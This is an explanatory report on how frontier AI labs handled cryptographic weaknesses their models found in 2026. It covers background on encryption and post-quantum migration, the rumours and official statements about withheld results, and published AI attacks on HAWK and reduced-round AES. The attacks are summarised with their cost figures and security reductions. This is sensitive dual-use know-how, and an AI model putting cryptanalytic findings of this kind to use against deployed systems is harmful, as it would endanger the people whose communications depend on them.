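# Secrecy and disclosure of AI-found cryptographic results at frontier AI labs

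## How cryptography is attacked and replaced

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Their models now do research mathematics, and some of it bears on cryptography, the techniques that keep messages, payments and software updates secret or authentic. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat those techniques. A cryptanalytic result is a finding that an attack on a scheme takes fewer resources than people believed, whether or not anyone could carry the attack out. A lab that holds such a result has to decide whether to publish it, whom to tell first and how much detail to give. Outsiders have to judge that decision with much less information than the lab has.

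In late November 2026, people speculated openly that labs were withholding results too dangerous to publish. The mathematician John D. Cook gave a reason to doubt this in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (2026). On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies confirmed that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), the agencies added that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. How serious such a discovery is depends on exactly what it weakens and how long the world would need to stop using the weakened cryptography.

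### Ciphers, key exchange and signatures

A browser uses three kinds of cryptography when it opens a secure website. It mostly uses a symmetric cipher, usually AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), for which the browser and server hold the same secret key. One side encrypts the data with the key and the other decrypts it. Anyone without the key sees only what looks like random data.

A key exchange lets two machines that have never been in contact agree on a shared key even while someone is listening. In the classic version, Diffie–Hellman, each side picks a secret number, sends the other a value computed from it, and combines its own secret with the value it receives. Both sides arrive at the same key. An eavesdropper who has copied both values would have to run the computation backwards to find the key.

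With key exchange alone, neither side knows whom it has agreed a key with. An attacker in the middle could agree one key with the browser and another with the server, and read the messages while passing them along. Signatures prevent this by letting the holder of a private key sign a message so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A website presents a certificate, in which a certification authority has signed a statement that a particular public key belongs to that site. The server then signs the key exchange with the matching private key.

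An attacker who breaks the key exchange can read traffic, and one who breaks the signatures can impersonate a bank or forge a software update. In *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), engineers at Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between visitors and its customers' websites, treat replacing key exchange and replacing signatures as separate migrations that differ in difficulty and urgency.

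### The hard problems underneath

Key exchange and signatures need a computation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. RSA, the oldest scheme still in wide use, multiplies two large primes, and reversing this means factoring the product. Elliptic-curve cryptography starts from a point on a curve and applies an addition rule to it a secret number of times. Reversing this means recovering that number from the start and end points, which is called the discrete logarithm problem.

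ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the newer US standards for key exchange and for signatures, rest on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In one typical lattice problem, the attacker gets a long list of equations in some hidden numbers, each made slightly wrong on purpose, and has to recover the numbers. School algebra would be enough if the equations were exact, but with the errors and enough unknowns, no known method finishes in a useful time. Both standards use structured lattices, whose grids follow an extra algebraic pattern that makes the schemes efficient. Unstructured lattices are less efficient but may give an attacker fewer ways to attack, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by outside cryptographers who reviewed one lab's results.

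Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Cryptographers believe they are because years of attacks have failed, though some have been tested for longer than others. RSA dates from the 1970s, elliptic-curve cryptography from 1985, and lattice-based cryptography from 1996. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would solve both factoring and discrete logarithms on a large enough quantum computer. No such computer exists yet, but cryptographers developed post-quantum cryptography in case one is built. These schemes run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist quantum ones.

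Better mathematics can also bring a quantum attack closer without any new hardware. Researchers used to think that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take a quantum computer with about 20 million qubits. In June 2025 Craig Gidney showed that fewer than one million would be enough. His paper moved the date of such an attack seven years closer, under an assumption about hardware growth that Cloudflare's engineers call a wild guess.

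AES substitutes, shuffles and mixes data with the key over many rounds, until nothing regular remains to exploit. It has no tidy equation underneath. Cook quotes Ian Cassels, who called cryptography "a mixture of mathematics and muddle", and puts AES and the hash function SHA-256 at the muddle end. RSA, elliptic curves and lattices are at the mathematics end, where a new theorem could weaken them. Nobody has proved that AES is safe either, but few people expect a mathematical breakthrough to break it. A quantum method called Grover's algorithm would in theory speed up the search for an AES key, but Cloudflare's engineers judge it impractical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trusts AES enough to use it as a yardstick, requiring the smallest version of ML-KEM to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key.

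A strong cipher doesn't protect data if the key exchange is broken, though. The exchange produces the AES key, so anyone who breaks the exchange gets the key and can read everything encrypted with it.

### What a security level measures

A security level of n bits means that the best known attack needs about 2^n operations. At 128 bits, that is roughly 3.4 × 10^38 operations.

A machine that performs a trillion operations a second would take about 10^19 years, nearly 800 million times the age of the universe, to complete an attack requiring 2^128 operations. It would complete an attack requiring 2^64 operations in 213 days, and a thousand such machines would finish in about five hours. Halving the exponent therefore reduces the work by a factor of 18 billion billion and makes an infeasible attack practical for a well-funded organisation.

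Each bit of security a scheme loses halves the work needed to break it. A result that takes a scheme from 128 bits to 120 therefore reduces the work by a factor of 256, but the attack is still infeasible. Readers can't tell from a headline like "researchers weaken encryption" whether anyone can now break the scheme in practice.

Security level is separate from key length. An RSA key has to be about 3,072 bits long to reach the 128-bit level, because known factoring methods are far better than trial and error. The level refers to the best *known* attack, so it can drop suddenly even if the scheme hasn't changed. Anthropic reported such a drop in 2026 for HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, whose keys would have to double in size to restore the old level.

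### Flaws in code, in parameters and in mathematics

Most cryptographic failures are programming errors. In the case of KyberSlash, many implementations of Kyber, the forerunner of ML-KEM, took slightly different amounts of time depending on secret data, so an attacker who measured the time could learn something about the secret. Cloudflare's code had the flaw, though the flaw did not affect Kyber as used in TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections. The maintainers of an affected product fix their own code and release an update, and neither the scheme nor the products that implemented it correctly have to change.

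Sometimes the code is correct and the keys are too small. Operators can fix this by generating larger keys under the same algorithm, though going from the lowest NIST security level to the highest typically more than doubles the data sent and the computing time. Many operators still add a safety margin in advance. Cloudflare's engineers are comfortable with the smallest size of ML-KEM, but the company uses the middle one because they expect attacks to improve over the coming decades. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends the highest level each application can support.

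A weakness in the underlying mathematics is worse, because it affects every correct implementation. SIKE was a key-exchange scheme with attractively small keys, and Google and Cloudflare tested it on real browser connections. Researchers broke it completely in 2022. Nobody could patch it, so anyone relying on it had to switch to another algorithm.

The practical effect of a mathematical result depends on how much it weakens a scheme. If the scheme loses a few bits of security, changing its parameters to use larger keys may be enough. If it loses far more, no sensible key size helps. A scare of the second kind came in April 2024, when Yilei Chen published a preprint with a new quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems close to those ML-KEM relies on. Experts took ten days to find the fatal bug. During that time, people asked what could replace ML-KEM if the attack improved, and there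 was no good answer. They briefly considered HQC, a scheme built on error-correcting codes, but saw that an adjusted ML-KEM would still perform much better. NIST chose HQC as a backup in March 2025, but it is slower and bulkier than ML-KEM on every measure.

Cryptographers routinely find mathematical flaws in candidate schemes that nobody uses yet. NIST opened a new competition for signature schemes in 2022 and published 40 submissions for review in July 2023. By February 2024 cryptographers had completely broken ten of them. Public review is meant to find such flaws before deployment, because an attack is more serious once a billion devices use the scheme.

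The usual safeguard is a hybrid, which runs an old scheme and a new one together and derives the key from both, so an attacker has to break both. Browsers mostly pair ML-KEM with X25519, an elliptic-curve exchange. This protects against bugs in new ML-KEM code and unexpected mathematical attacks on lattices. But if lattice cryptography is broken, the key is protected only by X25519, which a quantum computer could break.

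The NSA prefers ML-KEM alone to hybrids, and *Post-quantum key establishment, ten years later* (Ristic, 2026) describes the rift this has caused in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's protocols. The White House budget office allows hybrids in federal systems but calls them a resource-intensive stopgap. The mainstream technical view is that new algorithms should have a backup. That view looks stronger since SIKE was broken, and stronger still now that AI systems are searching for attacks.

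### Why replacement takes years

The easy half, where by Ristic's account the design came together with little drama, took ten years. Google ran its first browser experiment with post-quantum key exchange in July 2016, the year NIST opened its competition. NIST received 82 schemes, tested them over three rounds, picked four in 2022 and published final standards for three in August 2024: ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a bulkier signature scheme based on hash functions. The IETF didn't publish the last document needed for web connections until August 2026.

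Old equipment accounts for some of the delay. The first message of a secure connection used to fit into one network packet nearly every time, and many firewalls and load balancers came to depend on that. A hybrid key share takes 1,216 bytes where X25519 alone takes 32, which pushes the message past one packet. *Automatic Key Exchange*, by Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit, describes a Cloudflare scan of the servers behind its customers' websites in which about 0.34% failed to connect when the larger share came first. A browser maker cannot break even that small a fraction of sites. Cloudflare's engineers think Chrome would have moved five years sooner without these incompatibilities.

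An organisation also has to find its cryptography before it can replace it. Cryptography is built into web servers, door badges, pacemakers and satellites, often by suppliers who are no longer involved. When Cloudflare upgraded its internal connections in 2023, it asked every engineering team to stop work and list what their products connected to and how. This was by far the biggest job in the company's migration, even though many teams found that a routine update had already made the change. Some hardware has to be replaced entirely because, as Sabin notes in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (2026), certain protections stay in a piece of equipment for its entire working life.

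Certificates are even harder to replace. Post-quantum signatures are so large that substituting ML-DSA would push the opening exchange of a web connection past 10 kilobytes and break roughly 5% of connections on real networks, according to Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026). The favoured solution is a new format, the Merkle Tree Certificate, in which an authority signs a large batch of certificates together so that each one needs less data. The authorities then need new signing hardware, which auditors have to inspect. They also need approval from the root programs, which decide what browsers and operating systems trust. Cloudflare has applied to four of these programs, as Zorz reported in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026).

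After installing the new scheme, operators also have to disable the old algorithm. While a browser still accepts old certificates, an attacker who can forge one may block the new certificate and present the forgery. Disabling the old algorithm cuts off anyone who has not upgraded. Operators then have to replace any passwords and keys that the old system may have exposed.

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace a system's algorithms quickly, without rebuilding the system. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Russell Vought, 2026), a White House budget office memo to federal agencies, describes what this involves. An agile program reads the choice of algorithm from a configuration file instead of having it compiled in. Its protocols let the two ends negotiate a scheme they both support, and its key-storage hardware can hold more than one type of key. TLS already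 supported negotiation, which is a large part of why post-quantum key exchange reached most users as a routine software update. Agility shortens the next replacement but still requires an algorithm to switch to, and ML-KEM is the only post-quantum key exchange among the 2024 standards.

### What replacement cannot rescue

A forged signature does harm only if somebody accepts it. Once browsers and devices stop trusting the old scheme, forging its signatures achieves very little, so a migration that finishes before the attack arrives gives nearly full protection. The exceptions are devices that check updates against a built-in key nobody can change.

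An adversary can record encrypted traffic now and read it whenever an attack becomes available, whether that attack needs a quantum computer or only new mathematics. This practice is called "harvest now, decrypt later", and President Trump cited it as a present danger in the executive order on cryptographic migration he signed in June 2026. Changing the algorithm later protects new messages but not the copies already recorded.

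The risk therefore depends on how long the data must stay secret. A card payment from 2024 will be of no interest by 2034, but a diplomatic cable, a medical record or an informant's name may still be sensitive. For this reason, Vought's memo includes systems holding data that will still be sensitive in 2030 among those that agencies should move early.

### Migration in December 2026

The US deadlines come from two documents that people often confuse. The White House's executive order of 22 June, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), sets dates for the most important federal systems outside national security. The 2035 date is in Vought's memo of 24 June, although Matishak and Martin attribute it to the order.

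| Who | What has to change | By |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies (executive order) | Key exchange on high-value and high-impact systems | 31 December 2030 |
| Federal agencies (executive order) | Signatures on the same systems | 31 December 2031 |
| Federal contractors (a rule the order calls for) | Compliance with NIST's standards, post-quantum ones included | 31 December 2030 |
| Federal agencies (Vought's memo) | Remaining systems, depending on risk and available products | 2035 |
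| Google | Its own migration | 2029 |
| Cloudflare | Its own migration | End of 2027 |

Australia has set a deadline of 2030, the United Kingdom 2035, and the European Union either 2030 or 2035, depending on the use. Google announced its deadline in *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, citing progress on quantum computers and on estimates of the resources needed for factoring. The newest deadline is Cloudflare's, which the company moved from 2029 to 2027 on 3 December 2026, citing AI-accelerated research (Cloudflare, 2026).

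Key exchange on the web has moved quickly to post-quantum cryptography. The post-quantum share of human traffic reaching Cloudflare was 29% at the start of 2025, according to InfoQ (2025), and about half by the end of that year. By early December 2026 it had reached 73%, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). The share is lower when bots are included. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) puts it at 57.3% of all requests in the third quarter, up from 32.0% a year earlier.

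These numbers cover only the connection between visitors and one company's network, Cloudflare. There is usually a second connection, from Cloudflare to the server that holds the website. Among those servers, support for post-quantum key exchange rose from 0.5% in 2023 to 12.8% in September 2026 by Ahmad and colleagues' count, and to about 15% by another Cloudflare count that month. Subtracting the server figure from the visitor figure does not show how many visits lose their protection halfway, because the two measure different things. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains that the visitor figure counts requests, so busy sites weigh more, while the server figure gives a tiny blog the same weight as a bank. An eavesdropper can still choose to listen on the second connection, where most servers offer only the old key exchange.

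The move to post-quantum signatures has hardly started. The 73% of connections with post-quantum key exchange still rely on classical certificates to prove who is at the other end. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue post-quantum certificates by the end of March 2027. If someone found a practical way to forge RSA or elliptic-curve signatures before then, website operators would have no widely trusted post-quantum certificate to switch to.

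## Establishing what the labs have held back

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would not publish the methods. By then, outsiders had spent about six weeks trying to work out what the labs had held back, mostly from a gap in a list of papers and a blog post that relied on unnamed sources. They were right that the labs had held something back, but much of what they said about it is still unsupported by public evidence.

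It helps to sort the evidence by source. A rumour is a claim that nobody in a position to know has made under their own name. Testimony is a named person's report of what they have seen or heard, and it gets weaker with each person it passes through. An inference is a conclusion drawn from public facts. Official confirmation is an on-the-record statement from a lab or government body, and it confirms nothing beyond its exact wording.

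### The gap in the published mathematics

In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematical papers. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, put the number at 376 and noticed that cryptography was missing from the list. He drew on the blog of Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. Aaronson's sources had also suggested that large AI companies were quietly testing whether their internal models could break important cryptographic protocols.

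Because models were solving famous problems across mathematics, people inferred that they had probably found something in cryptography too and that the labs were withholding it. Cook accepted the lack of announced cryptographic results as slight evidence of this, but not as proof.

Such a gap is weaker evidence of a hidden result if a lab with nothing to hide would be likely to leave it too. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab is hiding a cryptographic result, and that a lab hiding one would certainly leave cryptography off its list. If a lab with nothing to hide would also leave it off 80% of the time, the gap raises the reader's estimate only to about 12%. If a lab with nothing to hide would leave it off just 20% of the time, the estimate rises to about 36%.

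Innocent gaps are probably common. Either a proof or a refutation of an ordinary conjecture makes a paper, but a failed attack on a cipher usually leaves nothing to publish, because nobody knows how to prove that the cipher is secure. So a very capable model could search cryptography for attacks, find none, and leave exactly the gap that Birch noticed.

Aaronson (2026) encountered a similar gap. He and Andris Ambainis had posed a conjecture about quantum computing in 2009, and he was surprised not to see it among OpenAI's October results. In early November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof it had obtained with an internal Claude model. Someone other than OpenAI had told Aaronson in confidence about an unpublished proof several weeks before that announcement. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had been hiding one.

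The labs had published some cryptanalysis, too. Anthropic released its attack on HAWK in July, when HAWK was still only a candidate for standardization. The release is equally consistent with a lab that holds back dangerous results and one that has found only harmless ones.

Cook's main reason for doubt, given on 28 November, was that the models had been settling conjectures, which he thought took less creativity than finding an attack on encryption. An attack needs a new idea, and proving a statement that mathematicians already believe, such as the Riemann hypothesis, breaks no encryption.

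He was right about the Riemann hypothesis, but AI models had also been overturning expert beliefs by then. In late October Aaronson reported that an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that any method for solving 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple conditions on n true-or-false variables can all hold at once, takes time exponential in n. The model found an algorithm that takes roughly exp(n/√log n). The gain grows very slowly with n, so this was not a practical attack. Cook's distinction holds, but it was not very reassuring by late November, because the model had found a new method for a problem that experts had thought would resist one, which is the sort of thing he said a cryptographic attack would require.

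### How one blog post became a rumour about factoring

On 25 November Aaronson went further, writing that he was "virtually certain", from multiple reliable sources, that AI labs were holding back one or more "bombshells" in cryptography. Basu and Sabin (2026) reported this three days later in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, adding that there was still no public demonstration that AI could break any widely used modern encryption.

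Aaronson was very sure that results existed but unsure what they were, and much of the retelling dropped his uncertainty. The News International's *Are AI labs hiding AI breakthrough that could crack the world's encryption?* (2026) quotes him saying that, until he saw details or heard directly from someone at a lab, he was "much, much less confident about the specific nature of those bombshells". He had no first-hand source, at least for what the results were.

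Aaronson's testimony is more credible than most second-hand accounts. The episode with his own conjecture shows that people tell him about unpublished AI results and that he keeps them confidential when asked. He also staked his reputation on a claim that could be proved wrong.

The rumour that grew out of the post was much more specific. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes how Elon Musk and others amplified Aaronson's claim until it became a story about AI factoring large numbers quickly, which would threaten RSA. Aaronson named no lab or problem in the sentence The News International quotes, but by 30 November the story was about Anthropic, OpenAI and factoring. The News International also reported that several researchers had heard "well-attested rumours" of polynomial-time algorithms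 that break public-key cryptography, the family that includes RSA and elliptic curves.

A polynomial-time factoring algorithm is one whose number of steps grows as some fixed power of the key length, so whether it threatens RSA in practice depends on that power. An algorithm that needed n^12 steps for an n-bit key would be polynomial, but it would take about 2^139 steps on a 3,072-bit key, while known factoring methods need about 2^128. Newsroom America also says that a polynomial-time factoring algorithm might still take an impractical amount of computing, and that there was no evidence beyond rumour that anyone had one.

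People found support for the rumour in public AI results. In September, an Anthropic engineer had used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number, but Claude's role was to coordinate the computing, and the work involved no new algorithm. In November, according to Newsroom America, Google DeepMind reported two weaknesses in RSA systems with 1,024-bit keys, half the standard length. Its AI agents had found them under human supervision. Both results made it easier to believe that labs were good at this kind of work, but neither was evidence of a secret factoring method.

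Another version of the story concerned P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly find every answer that it can quickly check. Basu and Sabin spent most of their article on it. If the answer were yes, almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory, though Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer, told them it would not necessarily be breakable in practice. Aaronson felt that a proof that the answer is no was not far off. Such a proof would leave today's ciphers as they are.

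Anthropic and OpenAI had not commented by 30 November. That day the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said he had seen a result that Anthropic would publish within 24 hours. He called it "very significant" and said it did not concern RSA. Anthropic released its papers on lattice cryptography the same day. Kobeissi gave the best testimony of the episode, because he said what he had seen and anyone could check it within a day.

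It also seemed to settle the wider rumour, since the lattice papers appeared to be the rumoured bombshell and outside reviewers found no threat in them to systems in use. On 2 December Sabin wrote that earlier viral rumours had proved overblown, though she added that the NSA's new warning pointed to further discoveries nobody had made public. The factoring story was overblown, as far as anyone can tell, but Aaronson's own claim was not.

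### "Everyone has just kept it quiet"

The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy asked on BBC Radio 4 why nobody was discussing "the problem which is at the heart of protecting all our electronic secrets". He said, "Some of us are thinking: maybe they've already solved it", and added that the implications would be so massive that "everyone has just kept it quiet". The News International printed his words on 28 November without naming the programme or the day of the broadcast.

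Du Sautoy said only "maybe", and he cited no document or source inside a lab. He based the claim on people not talking about the problem. This is the same argument from missing papers, so it isn't additional evidence.

The News International opened its article by saying that leading experts believed AI companies were sitting on "bombshell" revelations, but the experts it quoted were more cautious. Steven Murdoch of University College London said only that it was no longer clear where AI's limits in mathematics lay. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey thought it unlikely that any discovery would undo encryption by the end of the week. Newsroom America's article on the rumour quotes Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, on the Riemann hypothesis, but attributes no remarks about secrecy to him.

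Du Sautoy's sentence can be read in three ways. The first is only that the results exist, which one reliable person who has seen them could establish. The second is that firms are withholding them, which also requires that a firm has finished checking a result and chosen not to publish it, since a lab that is still verifying an attack is silent too. The third is that the firms have agreed with one another to stay silent. Establishing that would require evidence of contact between them, because two competitors can each keep the same kind of secret for their own reasons.

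### The agencies' statement of 2 December

In a joint announcement, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) gave the first official confirmation. They said American "SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". SI stands for Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. They added that, in their current assessment, recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

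A notice that the NSA issued alone that day uses a slightly different phrase, "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin quote from both documents, and much of the later confusion came from treating the two as one.

The joint statement confirmed that results existed and that more than one company had reported them. It denied only a threat that was both immediate and widespread, so there could still be an immediate threat to a few people, or one that will affect everyone in a few years. The agencies also said they had reached their assessment in consultation with the companies, so it was not fully independent of the people who held the results.

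They named no company or algorithm, and did not say how much weaker any scheme had become or when the companies had made their disclosures. They also did not say whether the disclosures went beyond what Anthropic had published two days earlier. The phrase "currently in use" doesn't settle that question, because browsers already use ML-KEM, one of the standards the lattice papers concern, for most of their connections.

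Two clues suggested that there were results beyond those in the lattice papers. The agencies referred to more than one company, but the lattice papers came only from Anthropic. The NSA also left the lattice-based standards unchanged in its guidance and told organisations to move to them, which would be odd advice if lattices were the problem. On 2 December, the existence of other results was still only a good inference.

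The NSA's notice was more alarming than the joint statement. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They are compatible if the threat is serious but some way off. The NSA was writing for people who run classified and military networks, where information must stay secret for decades and an adversary may already be recording the traffic.

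Eight technology companies backed the call for a faster transition that day: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Outsiders can infer very little from their endorsement about who had found what. Several of them sell the products that need upgrading, and a company can support migration without having discovered anything.

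### Guessing which algorithms

No algorithm had been named, so people who knew the field began to guess. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) collected the main claims as of 4 December.

| Who | What they said | What it rested on | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare | The matter is serious, and people should assume it affects RSA and elliptic curves | A briefing that he says Cloudflare received | Testimony about the briefing, advice about the algorithms |
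| Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA | People are over-reading the advisories, which describe a strategic priority and no tactical emergency | His reading of the advisories | Inference |
| Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library | The discovery may be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer | Which algorithms the NSA's guidance flags | Inference |
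| Bruce Schneier, a security writer | Someone had broken P-256, a common elliptic curve, in the cryptographer's sense of "broken" | One unnamed source that he considers reliable | Second-hand testimony |

Valsorda and Schneier point to the same kind of curve, but they may not independently corroborate each other, because Schneier's source may have drawn the same inference from the same NSA guidance. The guidance is also ambiguous. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA did not say anyone had broken or weakened the algorithms on its list, and that none of them were approved for national security systems anyway. The agency may just have been telling operators to remove algorithms that should never have been in those systems.

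Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people: they can count an attack as a break if it lowers a scheme's security level, even if it is impractical to run. His source could therefore be right even if every P-256 connection is still safe from eavesdroppers today.

Prince was the best placed of the four to know, since he said his company had received a briefing. But he advised people to *assume* that RSA and elliptic curves were affected, and a sensible executive would say that whether he knew they were or the briefing had left him unsure.

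In a short statement on 3 December, NIST expressed continued confidence in the post-quantum standards after assessing the research that Anthropic had reported. Soghoian points out that this research seems to be the published lattice work. NIST's only hint about the private disclosures was that it was assessing whether the current "quantum-vulnerable" standards, such as RSA and elliptic curves, were still adequate.

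*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That was a fair description of the public record on 3 December. But Soghoian's understanding is that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and that anyone who talks risks losing access to the most important event in their field. If so, the experts free to give interviews were mostly those who hadn't seen the results, and their calm was weak evidence about unpublished results.

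### What the labs confirmed

The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, then spoke on the record to the Financial Times. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". The centre also told the newspaper that the discovery concerned algorithms in use other than the lattice schemes, though Whitehouse saw no immediate threat. A second government had now officially confirmed the discovery, but it had learned of it from the NSA.

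On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI both posted a joint statement answering the question the agencies had left open. The labs said that on 2 December the government had been referring to their discoveries, which were unrelated to the lattice papers.

| Lab | Has confirmed | Has denied | Has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its researchers found weaknesses in deployed cryptography while testing unreleased models, and it reported them to the US government | An immediate threat to the public; any effect on NIST's post-quantum standards; any link to its lattice papers | The algorithms, the size of the weakness, the methods and the exact dates |
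| OpenAI | The same kind of finding, made separately and also reported | The same | The same |
| Google | Support for a faster migration | Nothing, in either joint statement it could have signed | Whether it holds unpublished results of its own |

The labs placed the weaknesses in "the underlying mathematics", which rules out a programming error in one company's product. They also said the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the problem. This statement and their advice to migrate point to the older key exchange and signature methods. A flaw in AES would need a different remedy, since post-quantum key exchange would still supply keys for the same cipher. The labs did not single out RSA or elliptic curves, however, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that neither the companies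 nor the government has said whether the findings weaken some mathematical assumptions or defeat them completely.

It is also unclear whether the labs found the same flaw. They wrote that their researchers "separately found weaknesses", which could mean that two teams found one flaw or two unrelated ones. The difference matters because if two labs found the same flaw within months, a third could too.

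The labs' reassurance differs slightly from the government's. The agencies had denied an immediate and widespread threat to the cryptography, whereas the labs denied an immediate threat to the public. The labs' denial is stronger because it omits "widespread", but an attack that only an intelligence service could afford, and would use on a handful of targets, might not count as a threat to the public.

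A day later, Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, summarised a report by Jim VandeHei of Axios, which her outlet had not verified. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began private talks in the summer with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. The labs said their models were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

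This testimony is several steps removed from its source, and its central claim is hard to interpret. Enough computing power will break even a sound cipher with a 128-bit key, if "enough" means 2^128 operations. The labs' belief is alarming only if they meant an amount that a company or a state could assemble, and the report gives no figure. That reading would fit the December statements well, since both would then describe a real mathematical advance and an attack that nobody can yet run.

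Two labs have acknowledged that they are withholding cryptographic results from the public while sharing them with the US government. Du Sautoy's suggestion that someone had "already solved" the central problem goes well beyond anything the labs or the agencies have confirmed.

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when", and by 5 December they were coordinating with each other at least enough to publish the same text. That doesn't show that they had agreed with each other beforehand to stay silent, because each could have reported to the government on its own and followed the same official advice. The pause that VandeHei describes would be a government request to stop research, which is different from an agreement between competitors to hide their findings.

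Outsiders cannot check the labs' claim to have reported the weaknesses "promptly", because the labs are also withholding the exact discovery dates. If the first talks took place in the summer, as VandeHei reports, more than two months passed before the public warning. But those talks may have been about the models' general progress, and the weaknesses may have been discovered later.

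## Judging what a new attack endangers

Anthropic and OpenAI have not said exactly what their unpublished results weaken, but AI systems have also produced several published attacks, and outsiders can work out whom those endanger. The size of the mathematical advance is a poor guide. A deep theorem may leave every real key as safe as before, while good programming alone can bring an old key within a government's budget. Six questions do most of the sorting:

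1. Does anyone use the target? An attack on a candidate scheme or a weakened test version exposes no data.
2. Does the attack work at the key sizes people use? An asymptotic improvement appears as keys grow very large and may be absent at real sizes.
3. Does it need a quantum computer? If so, nobody can run it yet, although traffic that someone records today may become readable later.
4. What does it cost? Some attacks need huge amounts of encrypted data or long access to the victim's equipment, as well as computing time.
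5. Is a replacement ready? A warning helps users much more if they have something to switch to.
6. Could someone soon improve it? A first attack is rarely the best one.

*What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) assesses the danger of an AI-assisted attack on RSA by whether the new algorithm makes the attack feasible at the scales people use in practice.

### Attacks on schemes nobody uses

HAWK was a candidate for a NIST signature standard and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find, develop and check an attack that effectively halves HAWK's strength. The work cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in lattices and mostly helped the model organise its work.

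"Half the strength" means that the exponent in the number of operations roughly halves, not the number itself. For HAWK-256, a small test version, the work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Birch describes this as the difference between impractical and a few hours on a single server.

The versions meant for real use held up better. Counting operations as HAWK's specification does, Anthropic's paper estimates that the attack takes at most 2^108 operations for HAWK-512, down from 2^150, and at most 2^182 for HAWK-1024, down from 2^288. A less cautious estimate gives about 2^81 and 2^147. Nobody can perform 2^108 operations, but 2^81 is uncomfortably close to feasible, since a million machines each doing a trillion operations a second would finish in four weeks.

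Doubling the key size would restore the old security level, but HAWK would then lose much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it. No user had to do anything, because nobody had deployed the scheme.

Anthropic's second result concerns AES-128, which encrypts data in ten rounds. Cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much margin the full cipher has. For another $100,000 or so, Mythos Preview made the best attack of its kind on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. Real systems use all ten rounds, and the attack is unusable even against seven, because the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 blocks of chosen data under one key. At 100 gigabytes a second, that would take about 200 trillion years.

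The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), called the two findings "very different in quality". They also differed in how hard they were to check. Anthropic's researchers could test the HAWK attack by running it from start to finish. Nobody can run the AES attack, so two researchers spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct, although the model had found it in a week. A lab can therefore hold a result for weeks before it knows whether the result is correct.

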